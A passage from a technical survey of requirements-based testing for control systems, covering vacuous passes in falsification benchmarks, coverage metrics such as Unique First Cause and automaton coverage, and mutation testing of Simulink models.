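A calculation supports their conclusion. The 2026 competition has the same rule, and its throttle holds ten constant levels between 0 and 61.2 degrees for 5 s each. If a tester draws the levels independently and uniformly, about 47% of runs contain a jump that triggers the rule. Vacuity is therefore a minor obstacle here compared with the gear rules, which fewer than 1% of runs triggered.

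It is less clear why the two-stage search helped annealing so much. Forcing the trigger into the first half of the run raised the number of violations. Dokhanchi and colleagues doubt that the extra time afterwards was the reason, because the rule covers only the 5 s after each change. The violation they print occurred at 20.8 s, still within the half of the input meant for finding a trigger.

Prabhu and Savaliya's generator did well on a looser version of the rule with a 2% tolerance. In 30 attempts of up to 800 simulations each, it found a violation of the rule for sudden rises 83% of the time, after 39 simulations on average. For sudden falls, it found one 70% of the time, after 48 simulations on average. The generator probably succeeded partly because the pedal could move again soon after the step, while the ratio was still under test. In the 2017 experiments, the throttle instead stayed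 constant for 5 s after each change, and Dokhanchi and colleagues noted that more frequent changes make violations easier to find.

The comparison method found no violations, but it too triggered the rule in every run. It used one fixed step, between 5 and 50 degrees, and varied only the second at which the step began. The results therefore show the value of searching over the shape of the input, not the value of triggering the rule. On average, even the worst of the fixed steps produced less than 5% of the permitted deviation in the air-to-fuel ratio. A campaign of such steps would have no vacuous runs but would hardly challenge the controller.

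*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the 0.8% rule with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. ATheNA combines robustness with a score written by an engineer, which in this case pushed the throttle towards sudden changes. It found a violation in nine of ten attempts, after 242 simulations on average. ForeSee, which had no such hint, found one in every attempt, after 2.5 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, needed an average of 1.3.

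Random sampling found nothing in ten attempts. At its 2017 success rate, about nine of the ten should have succeeded, so the set-ups must have differed in some way that the reports don't explain, and the results from the two years are not directly comparable.

### The magnet benchmark and antecedents that depend on outputs

The rule for the neural network that levitates a magnet, another ARCH benchmark, applies whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance. In 2026, every tool that tried the standard version with three constant reference levels found a violation in all ten attempts, and so did random sampling. The version with the wider tolerance separated the tools:

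| Method | Three constant reference levels | Input shape chosen by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ForeSee | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10 | not entered |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The organizers' independent check confirmed the violations from ForeSee and GLLMPro, but not those from random sampling and ARIsTEO. FReaK, which had done well on this version in 2025, did not take part.

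Vacuity-aware falsification was not among the eight tools entered in 2026, and it would probably have added little. The reference ranges from 1 to 3, and the wider tolerance is at most 0.125. Because the magnet takes time to move, almost any change of reference leaves it outside the tolerance and triggers the rule. The tools differed in how well they found a bad response to the change.

Interface-aware scores would not help on this benchmark either. Every comparison in the formula involves the magnet's position, which is an output, so by the definitions above, output robustness equals ordinary robustness and input vacuity is 0 on every run. The gear rules have the same problem because their formulas include only the gear, while the tester controls the throttle and the brake. All 1,989 vacuous runs from the earlier campaign would therefore have an input vacuity of 0.

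Ferrère and colleagues acknowledge that an antecedent may depend on outputs, and they describe input vacuity as complementary to the antecedent-failure check. For example, a rule might apply when an input $x$ and an output $y$ are both at least 0. If $x$ stays negative, input vacuity is positive and exposes the vacuous run. If $x$ is positive but $y$ stays negative, input vacuity is 0 and only the antecedent-failure check detects the problem. Input vacuity applies to formulas of any form, while the antecedent-failure check needs an implication.

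The braking scores given earlier depended on declaring the gap an input. The gap is an input to the controller but not to the closed loop, because the tester sets only the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap also depends on how the car brakes. If the engineers declare the gap an output, all three runs have an input vacuity of 0 and count as non-vacuously true, including the two in which the controller did nothing.

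Declaring the gap an input restores the distinction but changes what the scores mean. An infinite output robustness then means that any brake signal would have satisfied the requirement with the same gap over time, although in the closed loop a different brake signal would have produced a different gap. A controller that brakes gently at 40 m and never lets the gap fall below 20 m gets the same infinite score as one that never brakes behind a distant vehicle.

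Antecedent-first search can still work, because it simulates the whole loop and can adjust the motion of the vehicle ahead to shrink the gap. If the first stage fails, however, the engineers can't tell why. The search may have been too weak, the traffic model may not allow a close approach, or the controller may have learned to keep its distance. Running the same inputs with the brake signal held at zero helps distinguish these cases. If the gap then falls below 20 m, the traffic was harsh enough to trigger the rule, and the controller's braking had kept the gap above that threshold.

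## Coverage metrics for how much of a requirement the tests exercised

A run that brings the gap below 20 m exercises the braking rule, but only in one way. The vehicle ahead may have slowed gently, and the controller may have had most of its one second to spare. The number of runs that triggered the rule doesn't show whether the campaign covered any other conditions.

The campaign's verdict doesn't tell them either. A falsification campaign usually stops at its first violation, so it reports at most one fault. From a clean campaign, engineers learn little about whether the design is correct, as Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*. They and others therefore measure thoroughness separately. The tester draws up a set of test goals $C$, and the coverage of a test suite $T$ is the share of those goals that its tests meet:

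$$K(C,T) = \frac{\text{number of goals in } C \text{ that some test in } T \text{ meets}}{\text{number of goals in } C}$$

Metrics differ mainly in what they count as a goal.

| Metric | What the tests have to reach | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Property coverage | Each subformula, in a way that shows it matters | The formula |
| Unique First Cause | Each condition in the formula, at a moment when it alone decides the outcome | The formula |
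| Location or transition coverage | Each location or transition of an automaton built from the formula | The formula |
| Mode coverage | Each setting of the switches inside the system model | Access to the model |
| Signal-feature coverage | Many different values of properties such as the mean or peak of each internal signal | Access to the model |

### Conditions that decide the outcome

Tan, Sokolsky and Lee proposed property coverage for LTL in 2004, drawing on vacuity detection. Bartocci and colleagues describe it as a metric that works on the formula's syntax tree, altering the requirement and checking which subformulas the tests cover.

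In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict criterion for program code, to get a more practical metric for black-box tests. MC/DC requires tests to show that each basic condition in a decision can change the decision's result by itself. Their version for LTL formulas is Unique First Cause coverage. Suppose the formula is "eventually $a$ or $b$", and in some run $a$ becomes true at step 2 and $b$ at step 5. The run satisfies the formula at step 2 because of $a$, so it tests $a$ but not $b$.

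For "always", the run has to pass through a moment when one condition alone keeps the formula true. If $A$ is the part inside "always" and $a$ describes such a moment, the goal is:

$$A \;\mathbf{U}\; (a \land \mathbf{G}\,A)$$

In words, $A$ holds until a moment when $a$ is true, and $A$ continues to hold from then on. The braking rule gives two goals of this kind. Let $n$ mean that the gap is below 20 m, and let $b$ mean that the brake signal exceeds 0.5 at some point in the next second, treated here as a single condition. The rule is then $\mathbf{G}(n \rightarrow b)$, and its goals are:

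- a moment when $n$ and $b$ are both true, so that only the braking keeps the rule satisfied
- a moment when both are false, so that only the distance keeps the rule satisfied

If the gap never falls below 20 m, $n$ is never true in any run. If the controller holds the brake on from the start, $b$ is never false in any run. The metric therefore detects both kinds of vacuous pass described earlier for this rule.

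Reaching 100% coverage of the rule is still easy. A single gentle approach meets both goals if the controller doesn't brake while the gap is 26 m for 10 s, then brakes when the gap drops to 15 m.

Whalen and colleagues tried the metric on the mode logic of a flight guidance system, whose 293 LTL requirements produced 887 goals. A model checker found a test for 715 of them and proved that no run of the model could meet the other 172, about 19%, which meant the formula was vacuous in each of those cases. Many of these cases were harmless because the model's behavior was stricter than the requirement specified. But the number startled the researchers, and they found several weaknesses in the requirements that they hadn't known about.

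They also measured how much of the model the tests exercised. A suite with one test per requirement, where a test could pass without triggering the requirement's antecedent, exercised only 32% of the model's transitions. Requiring every antecedent to occur at least once raised this to 90%, and Unique First Cause raised it to 99%. But by the stricter MC/DC measure, the Unique First Cause tests covered only 54% of the model.

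The main reason was that many requirements named a condition without defining it. For example, one requirement says that the system must be active when it is in independent mode. Six variables determine whether it is in that mode, but the requirement mentions only the mode's name, so its goals don't include the variables. Whalen and colleagues concluded that the specification needed further requirements to define such conditions. If tests cover the formulas well but the model badly, requirements may therefore be missing.

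### Coverage against random tests of the same size

Test suites that satisfy a useful metric should at least find more faults than random suites. Staats, Whalen and colleagues checked this on four commercial avionics systems in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing: Evaluation of Effectiveness*. They inserted 600 faults into each system, one at a time, and compared suites that satisfied each metric with random suites of about the same total length. The table gives the average share of faults each suite detected.

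| System | Antecedent coverage | Random, same size | Unique First Cause | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWM 1 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| DWM 2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Latctl Batch | 59.0% | 62.1% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Vertmax Batch | 46.9% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 72.2% |

Unique First Cause suites beat random suites on three of four systems. Antecedent coverage, which only requires each antecedent to occur once, did no better than random testing overall. Staats and colleagues say that random suites always beat it, but antecedent coverage has the higher average in their own results for Vertmax Batch.

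They blame the poor results partly on the tool that generated the tests. A model checker looks for the shortest run that meets a goal and leaves most inputs at their default values, so the resulting test does almost nothing else, whereas a random test exercises at least some other behavior. A human tester guided by the same metric would probably write better tests, but the coverage percentage would be the same.

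The exception, DWM 2, shows how much a formula's wording can affect coverage. Many of its requirements compared a variable with the sum of two values, each chosen from its own short list of cases. Merging the lists into one list of combined cases keeps the meaning but makes the conditions more complex and gives the tests more goals to meet. Two teams could therefore report different coverage for the same tests and logically equivalent formulas.

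### An automaton built from the formula

Unique First Cause doesn't capture timing unless the formula is written out step by step. An automaton does, because it reads a trace one sample at a time and its current location records what the formula still requires. If a monitor checks the braking rule every 0.1 s, and we ignore the end of the 30 s window, the automaton needs 12 locations: one for when no response is due, ten for how long a response has been pending, and an error location for when the one-second limit has passed without a response.

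Bartocci and colleagues build such an automaton from a formula in interface-aware STL, which declares the inputs and outputs. They call it a symbolic automaton because each transition is labeled with a condition on real-valued signals, such as $a \ge 4$, instead of a single symbol. Location coverage is the share of locations that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of transitions that they take.

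Their worked example has inputs $a$ and $b$ and outputs $c$ and $d$. The rule applies whenever $a$ has been at least 4 for two steps in a row. If $b$ is then zero or negative, $c$ must be at least 4 at that step or the next. If $b$ is positive, $d$ must be at least 6 at that step or the next. The automaton has five locations and 14 transitions. One of the systems they test against this rule is faulty, and computes its outputs as follows:

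$$c = 2a + b \qquad\quad d = a + 10 - b$$

They run two tests on it, each three steps long:

| Test | Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | inputs $a$, $b$ | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 2 |
| A | outputs $c$, $d$ | 8, 11 | 10, 12 | 8, 11 |
| B | inputs $a$, $b$ | 4, 2 | 4, −8 | 2, 2 |
| B | outputs $c$, $d$ | 10, 12 | 0, 22 | 6, 10 |

In test A, $a$ reaches 4 for only one step, so the rule never applies. The automaton moves from its initial location to the one that records a high $a$, and back. In test B, the rule applies at step 2. Since $b$ is negative and $c$ is 0, the automaton moves to a location where it waits for $c$. At step 3, $c$ is 6, which meets the requirement just in time.

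Together the tests visit three of the five locations (60%) and take five of the 14 transitions (36%). Neither test violates the formula, but test B comes close. If $b$ had stayed at −8 at step 3, $c$ would have been −4 and the automaton would have entered its error location. The unvisited locations can help in choosing what to try next.

### Adaptive testing

Bartocci and colleagues turn this hint into a search method. Adaptive testing treats each unvisited location as the target of a game between the tester, who chooses the inputs, and the system, which responds with outputs. The system isn't an opponent in this game, but it doesn't try to help either. The method has five steps:

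1. Translate the formula into a symbolic automaton.
2. Pick a location that no test has visited yet as the target.
3. Work backwards from the target to find a route to it. At a force location, the tester can choose an input that brings the run closer to the target whatever the system does. At a cooperative location, an input exists that brings the run closer, but only if the system produces a suitable output. From a no-hope location, no route leads to the target. The program adds a cooperative move to the route only when no more force moves are available.
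4. Follow the route on the real simulator. At a force location, a solver picks a suitable input and the program runs one simulation. At a cooperative location, the program searches for an input that makes the system produce the output it needs.
5. If that search fails, delete the transition and look for another route. Otherwise continue to the target, then pick a new one. Stop when no unvisited location is left or the simulation budget runs out.

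The search in step 4 uses particle-swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate inputs moves through the input space, each towards the best points that it and the group have found so far. Each candidate requires one simulation, and the search stops as soon as a candidate triggers the wanted transition.

Suppose the target in the example is the error location. The tester can force the first move by setting $a$ to 4. Next, the tester sets $a$ to 4 again and makes $b$ negative so that the rule applies, but the run gets closer to an error only if the system keeps $c$ below 4. The same is true one step later. For the faulty system, the swarm has to find a $b$ negative enough to lower $c$.

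Adaptive testing needed 133 simulations to reach all five locations of the faulty system's automaton. It entered the error location in two ways, once because $c$ stayed too low and once because $d$ did. Ordinary falsification would have stopped after finding the first.

Bartocci and colleagues also tested a system that satisfies the rule, with $c = a$ and $d = a + b + 2$. The test used 390 simulations and reached only two of the automaton's five locations (40%). The paper later gives 60%, which can't be right because the system always responds at once, so the automaton never has to wait for it. Most of the method's effort went into transitions that the system can never take.

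The unvisited locations are evidence that this system satisfies a stricter rule than the one it was given, one that does not allow the extra step to respond. They do not prove it, because the swarm may have missed an input that reaches them.

### The aircraft elevator

The larger trial used a Simulink model of an aircraft's elevators, the control surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up and down. The model has 426 state variables, takes the pilot's command as input, and outputs the positions of the left and right elevators. The requirement is that after the command rises quickly and then goes a set period without rising quickly, the elevator must settle close to the command within a time limit. The automaton for this requirement has 241 locations.

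| Method | Goal | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive testing | Reach the error location | 32 | Violation found |
| Falsification by particle swarm | Violate the formula | 12,000 | No violation found |
| Adaptive testing | Cover all locations | 12,986 | 110 locations (46%) |
| Random testing | Cover all locations | 12,000 | 10 locations (4%) |

Adaptive testing found the violation in two minutes, more than half of which it spent loading the model, while falsification ran for almost two and a half hours.

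Most of the coverage came early, and the rate of new locations then fell steeply. With only 1,000 simulations and nine settings of the swarm, adaptive testing visited between 38 and 50 locations. Bartocci and colleagues suggest using the rate of new locations to decide when to stop testing.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Random testing drew each of 40 command values independently, and falsification searched over 40 free values at once. Independent values jump up and down constantly, so they rarely produce a sharp rise followed by a long enough period without another. Most of the random runs may therefore have been vacuous. *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same elevator model, used square waves, which jump and then stay level and need only two numbers, an amplitude and a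 frequency. A baseline with such inputs would have been harder to beat. The 2020 paper also doesn't report repeated runs of the comparison, although both kinds of search involve chance.

### Switches inside the model

A controller can have operating modes that do not appear in the formula. A fuel controller, for example, may behave differently when the driver presses the pedal almost to the floor. Tests that never reach that mode may cover every part of the formula and still miss a fault.

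Dokhanchi, Zutshi and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements driven falsification with coverage metrics*, combined falsification with coverage of a model's modes. Thekkalore Srinivasa, a coauthor, describes the tool in a 2016 thesis, *Instrumentation and Coverage Analysis of Cyber Physical System Models*. The tool finds the blocks that make a Simulink model branch. A switch block passes on one of two signals, so it has two modes. A saturation block clips a signal between a lower and an upper limit, so it has three. The tool adds outputs to the model that show each block's current mode and how far the signals are from changing it.

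The tester can then ask for a particular mode. If $\varphi$ is the original requirement and $p$ means that the system is in the wanted mode, the search tries to violate:

$$\varphi \;\lor\; \neg\,\mathbf{F}\,p$$

A run violates this formula only if it reaches the mode and breaks the requirement. While the system is in another mode, the optimizer can reduce the distance to $p$.

Thekkalore Srinivasa tested this on a small model from Toyota with one switch. A violation is possible only when eight inputs all fall within particular tenths of their ranges, which happens by chance once in 100 million tries. In 25 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations each, ordinary falsification never found a violation. The version that aimed for the mode succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts, after 540 simulations on average. The model seems to have been made for this purpose, and the tester knew which mode to aim for.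 The result therefore shows that the guidance works when an engineer has a mode in mind, but it is weaker evidence about campaigns where nobody knows where the fault is.

A second experiment, on the fuel-control benchmark, tested only whether the search could reach a certain combination of modes. Guided search succeeded in all 30 attempts and random sampling in 20. Thekkalore Srinivasa first had to change the model. The power mode started at a throttle angle of 90 degrees, which was also the top of the input range, so a search would have had to hit exactly 90. Lowering the threshold to 88 made the mode reachable in practice. A mode can therefore go unvisited because the input range was badly chosen.

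Counting modes is easier than covering the continuous state space, which the patent *Automated test generation for structural coverage for temporal logic falsification* describes as intractable for systems with many real-valued variables. The number of mode combinations still grows quickly. The two switches and two saturation blocks in the fuel-control experiment have 36 combinations, and each further switch doubles the number. The patented method therefore steers the search first towards the combinations that earlier tests visited least.

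### Features of internal signals

Most blocks in a Simulink model compute something at every step, so running the model activates nearly all of it. Conventional coverage is therefore close to 100% early in testing. In the 2025 study, Bartocci and colleagues found that an average of 7.6 random tests sent values through more than 90% of the signals in their models, and a single test reached every signal in the automatic transmission model.

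They therefore measure how widely the tests vary each internal signal. They describe a signal by ten features, including its mean, standard deviation, peak and highest frequency. For each feature, they divide its range into $N$ equal bins and check which bins contain the value from at least one test. The coverage of the feature is the largest $N$ for which at least 95% of the bins are occupied. With fewer than 20 bins, every bin must be occupied, because one empty bin is more than 5% of the total.

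In one illustration, eight tests fill all the bins when the range is divided into six, but only seven bins when it is divided into 12. The whole model's score is the average over the chosen signals and features.

Unlike a percentage, this number has no upper limit. More tests can always fill finer bins, so testing is never complete by this measure. A score of 15, say, has no obvious meaning by itself, but scores are useful for comparing test suites on the same model.

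Bartocci and colleagues wrote a test generator that raises the score, again using a particle swarm, and tried it on five Simulink models with a total of ten STL formulas. They inserted 219 faults, one at a time, and counted a fault as detected if some test satisfied the formula on the original model and violated it on the faulty copy. They repeated each method 30 times.

- The share of faults detected was about 26% higher on average than with the best of the eight other methods, which included three falsification tools, adaptive random testing and MathWorks' own test generator.
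- None of the other methods detected 57 of the 219 faults. These included all ten in which a comparison such as "less than" had changed to a different one. The new generator detected all ten.
- After about five hours, its best runs had detected every fault in most of the models.

The falsification tools were at a disadvantage because they had to search each faulty copy separately, and Bartocci and colleagues divided the time budget equally among the copies. For the elevator model, 20,000 s divided among 78 copies leaves a little over four minutes for each. In contrast, the whole budget went to a single feature-coverage test suite, which the researchers then ran on every copy. They say that judging falsification properly would need further study.

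A second version of the generator targeted only features that correlated with the formula's robustness. It covered those features more thoroughly, but on these models it detected about as many faults as the version that varied the system's internal behaviour broadly without using the formula.

### Why 100% may be out of reach, or worth little

A system that always satisfies its formula can never enter the automaton's error location, so Cabrera Castillos, Dadeau and Julliand (2014), in *Coverage Criteria for Model-Based Testing using Property Patterns*, assume that no run of a correct model takes a transition into an error state. The error location is easy to leave out of the coverage count, but it is harder to handle goals that some correct controllers could meet and the controller under test can't.

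The 12-location automaton for the braking rule shows the effect. Assume that the tests are as thorough as possible.

| Controller | Locations it can reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes within 0.2 s | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Sometimes takes 0.9 s, never longer | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Sometimes fails to brake in time | 12 of 12 | 100% |

The best controller gets the lowest coverage because it never uses the time the rule allows. A thorough campaign on the fast controller would therefore fail a target such as "at least 80% of locations", while a campaign on a controller that is barely quick enough would pass. The 46% on the elevator is hard to interpret for the same reason. The other 131 locations may be impossible to reach, or the search may have missed them.

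For the flight guidance system, a model checker could prove which goals were impossible, and the engineers could remove them from the count. With a simulator alone, an engineer has to judge the unmet goals one by one.

Goals also differ in importance, but a plain percentage counts them equally, so waiting in traffic adds as much to the score as responding to an emergency. Cabrera Castillos and colleagues point out that some transitions in such an automaton exist only to let time pass or to absorb events that the requirement doesn't mention. They define criteria that count only the transitions labelled with the requirement's own events.

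High coverage does not help if the formula is wrong. Suppose the earlier controller, which taps the brake but still lets the car roll into the vehicle ahead, taps only when the gap is below 20 m. Its runs meet one of the rule's two Unique First Cause goals while the gap is large and the other once the tapping starts, so the tests reach 100% coverage even though the car crashes.

A missing requirement has no effect on the coverage percentage, because the tester derives the goals from the formulas that exist. Low coverage is often more informative about the formula than high coverage. If the engineers repeatedly fail to meet a goal, they have a reason to reread the requirement, as with the 172 impossible goals for the flight guidance system.

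### Coverage of learned controllers

Two of the five models in the 2025 study have neural controllers: the network that levitates a magnet and the recurrent network that controls a steam condenser. Signal-feature coverage found more faults than the other methods in both. The 60 faults in these two models were changes to the Simulink diagram, such as added noise, a constant offset or a plus sign turned into a minus, and none came from training. The study therefore doesn't show how well the metric would expose a network's learned wrong response to a rare situation.

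The other trials described here used conventional systems: avionics logic for Unique First Cause, the elevator for automaton coverage and a fuel controller for mode coverage. Testers can also apply the formula-based metrics to a learned controller, since these need only the traces. Mode coverage is less suited to learned controllers because of the number of modes. A hand-written controller may have a handful of switches, each chosen by an engineer for a reason. In a network whose neurons are either on or off, every neuron acts as a switch, so 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ combinations, few of which mean anything to an engineer.

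Neuron coverage avoids the combinations by counting neurons one at a time. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Because it doesn't involve the formula, a campaign could reach 100% neuron coverage of the braking controller without ever bringing the gap below 20 m, and so without testing the rule. A campaign could also test the rule at many speeds and distances while never activating neurons that matter only on an icy road. Formula-based coverage would not reveal that omission, so the two measures can complement each other.

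Testers of ordinary code face a similar problem, because a test can execute a statement without checking its effect. *Are We There Yet?*, by Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues, discusses a stricter measure, checked coverage, which counts a statement only if it contributes to an outcome that the test checks. Simple neuron coverage counts a neuron even if its output had no influence on whether the controller met the requirement.

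## Inserting faults to find what the requirements would miss

Engineers can check whether a requirement protects a behaviour by breaking that behaviour on purpose. In mutation testing, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a system, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one. The tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

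The studies in the previous section inserted faults to compare sets of tests. The same procedure can test the requirements. If engineers change how a controller behaves and no run violates any formula, the formulas may not constrain that behaviour.

### Why a mutant survives

Suppose the braking controller raises the brake signal to 0.8 within 0.2 s whenever the gap is below 20 m, and otherwise leaves the brake off. The engineers make four mutants and test each against the braking rule, which requires a brake signal above 0.5 within 1 s.

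| Mutant | When it survives | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake signal always 0 | If the gap never falls below 20 m in the tests | The tests are too weak |
| Brakes to 0.81 instead of 0.8 | Always | The change is harmless |
| Brake signal always 1 | Always | No requirement covers unnecessary braking |
| Brakes 0.5 s later than the original | Always | The change is harmless, or the rule is too lenient |

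Harsher traffic kills only the mutant that never brakes. The other three satisfy the rule on every trace, so someone has to decide whether their behaviour is acceptable. The late mutant is hard to judge because, if the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 m/s, the extra half-second uses up 10 m of the 20 m gap.

As noted earlier, nothing in the specification stops a controller from braking all the time. The engineers could add:

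$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{gap} > 50 \;\rightarrow\; \text{brake} < 0.1\big)$$

The mutant violates this formula as soon as the vehicle ahead is more than 50 m away. If the gap grows gradually, the consequent needs no time operator, because the controller should have released the brake well before the gap reaches 50 m.

Another mutant brakes fully whenever the gap is below 50 m. It satisfies both formulas, but if it starts 40 m behind a stationary queue, it never closes the gap. The engineers then have to decide whether to add a requirement about that too.

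*MutDafny* (2025) gives some idea of how often survivors point to a weak specification. It studied programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification. A proof covers every input, so weak tests can't explain a survivor. The researchers examined 284 survivors from 24 randomly selected files:

- 157 (55%) were equivalent to the original program.
- 77 (27%) hinted at weaknesses in the specification, and stronger specifications killed them.
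- 50 (18%) allowed no clear conclusion.

In a simulation campaign, weak tests add survivors of their own, so the share that points to the specification will probably be smaller.

### What a proved design leaves unconstrained

Model checking also covers every run, so it isolates the question of whether the specification is adequate. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi start from a design that satisfies its specification. They call a part of the design uncovered if it could be changed without violating the specification.

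A mutant either flips an output or control signal in a single state of the design or fixes a control signal at 0 or 1 throughout. Mutants leave input signals unchanged because the design does not control them. In the braking example, a mutant may change the brake signal but not the speed of the vehicle ahead. Low coverage can mean that the specification is incomplete or that the design contains redundant parts.

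It also matters whether a change is permanent or momentary, as Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, show. Consider a lamp that is always on:

- The requirement "the lamp is on at some point" fails if the lamp is permanently off, but it survives a single flicker.
- The requirement "the lamp is always on or always off" survives a lamp that is permanently off, but it fails after a single flicker.

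A tester who inserts only permanent faults will therefore miss some gaps in a specification. For example, the controller that taps the brake while rolling into the vehicle ahead behaves like a mutant whose brake signal drops out for 0.4 s of every 0.5 s, and no mutant with a constant brake signal would reveal that gap.

Todorov, Taha and Boulanger, in *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, show how surviving mutants can guide someone writing requirements. Their example program has two inputs, $a_1$ and $a_2$. It outputs $b = a_1$ if $a_1 > 0$ or $a_2 < 0$, and $b = a_2$ otherwise. They made 22 mutants of this program and added requirements until none survived.

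| Requirement added | Mutants killed so far |
|---|---|
| $b$ equals $a_1$ or $a_2$ | 5 of 22 |
| If $a_1 > 0$, then $b = a_1$ | 14 of 22 |
| If $a_2 < 0$, then $b = a_1$ | 16 of 22 |
| If $a_1 \le 0$ and $a_2 \ge 0$, then $b = a_2$ | 22 of 22 |

After the second requirement, a coarser metric that counts whole lines of code already reported 100% coverage, although eight mutants survived.

Together, the last three requirements fix the output for every possible input, so they amount to a second copy of the program. Most specifications shouldn't be expected to do this. Chockler and colleagues reject another coverage metric for a similar reason, because they want specifications to be much more abstract than the designs they describe. A requirement such as "brake within 1 s" is supposed to leave the controller some freedom, so a mutant that behaves differently but still meets the requirement should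 survive.

### Property-based mutation testing

Ordinary mutation testing counts a mutant as killed if its output differs visibly from the original's. Mutants of a Simulink model meet this criterion easily, because nearly any change reaches the output. For example, a fault that raises a car's top speed from 90 to 91 changes the output, but both speeds are within a limit of 120.

Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, therefore tie the definition to a formula $\varphi$. Let $O(t,M)$ be the trace that test $t$ produces on the original model $M$, and $O(t,M')$ the trace it produces on the mutant $M'$. The test $\varphi$-kills the mutant if:

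$$O(t,M) \models \varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad O(t,M') \not\models \varphi$$

In words, the original satisfies the formula and the mutant violates it. A mutant is $\varphi$-trivially different if no possible test $\varphi$-kills it, and such mutants don't count. The score of a test suite is then:

$$\mathcal{MS}_\varphi = \frac{\text{number of mutants that the suite } \varphi\text{-kills}}{\text{number of mutants that are not } \varphi\text{-trivially different}}$$

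No algorithm can always decide which mutants belong in the denominator. Bartocci and colleagues approximate it with a search that knows where the fault is. With $\rho$ for robustness, $s$ for the internal signal at that place in the original and $s'$ for the same signal in the mutant, the search looks for a test $t$ that achieves:

$$\max_t\; \lVert s - s' \rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(O(t,M),\varphi) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \rho(O(t,M'),\varphi) < 0$$

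Maximizing the distance between the signals favours inputs on which the fault has a large effect. If 30 runs of the search, each with up to 1,000 iterations, find no suitable test, the researchers treat the mutant as trivially different. The search can't replace ordinary test generation, because testers don't normally know where the faults are.

They tried the method on an automatic transmission and an aircraft elevator system. The transmission formula requires vehicle speed to stay at most 120 mph and engine speed at most 4500 rpm. The elevator formula, much like the one in the adaptive testing trial, requires the elevator to settle close to the pilot's command within a time limit. For each model, they compared a suite of varied random tests with a suite from a falsification tool, which searched for a violation on each mutant.

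| Model | Test suite | Ordinary score | Property-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Random | 47 of 47 (100%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Transmission | Falsification | 46 of 47 (98%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| Elevator | Random | 74 of 83 (89%) | 39 of 83 (47%) |
| Elevator | Falsification | 70 of 83 (84%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |

The random tests for the transmission would have missed nearly half the faults that can break the requirement, although they look perfect by the ordinary score. Combining the two suites would not have helped much, since neither caught 64 of the 130 relevant mutants. As in the 2025 signal-feature study, these included all ten mutants with a changed comparison, which had the same robustness as the original on every test.

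These faults were hard to find but did not need many tests. The directed search covered all 47 transmission mutants with four tests and all 83 elevator mutants with 12.

Falsification did no better than random testing, which is surprising because it searches for inputs that violate the formula. One possible reason is that the tool searched only for violations on the mutant, and a test doesn't count if the original violates the formula on the same inputs. In the transmission runs that Dokhanchi and colleagues counted, the engine often exceeded 4500 rpm without any inserted fault, so the original may also have violated the formula on some of the inputs the tool found.

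Property-based mutation testing measures the quality of the tests, and its definition hides missing requirements. Under the braking rule, the mutant that always brakes fully is trivially different, so the score excludes it. In the 2023 experiments, this exclusion hid no missing requirements, because all 30 excluded mutants only took the absolute value of signals that were never negative, and so behaved exactly like the original. But an engineer looking for gaps in a specification should check the excluded mutants for any that clearly change the behaviour without violating any of the formulas.

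A relevant mutant can also be a minor fault. If a test brings the original to just under the 120 mph limit, a mutant that goes slightly faster can violate the requirement.

### Requirements that move with the fault

A mutant can also survive a requirement that seems to cover it, if the fault changes the value that the requirement compares against. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval holding pattern, whose width is twice their turning radius. One mutant reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of 6%, but the mutant passed because the test calculated the expected width from the reduced speed.

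The tests for this module originally killed 12 of 46 mutants. When Canedo instead calculated the expected width from published procedures, the tests killed 21. Eight of the nine additional kills came from no longer using the aircraft's own speed. Of the other survivors, fifteen were in functions that the tests never called, and four survived because a time limit was several minutes too long. These figures come from a single system, and its developer also wrote the study.

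The braking rule has the same weakness if the monitor reads the gap from the controller's own sensor. Suppose a mutant adds 10 m to every sensor reading. At a true gap of 12 m, the sensor shows 22 m, so the rule doesn't apply and the mutant passes without braking. The monitor should take the true gap from the simulated plant instead.

Canedo notes that the air-fuel formulas in the ARCH benchmarks constrain a normalized quantity that the model itself computes. This might hide faults there too, but Canedo did not test whether it does. Vacuity checks would not detect the problem, because replacing either side of such a comparison with "false" still makes the formula fail.

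### Costs in an industrial pilot

In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) report on a pilot at DUCO, a ventilation systems manufacturer. They mutated three production models and ran the company's existing tests, which check behaviour with assertions built into the models rather than STL formulas.

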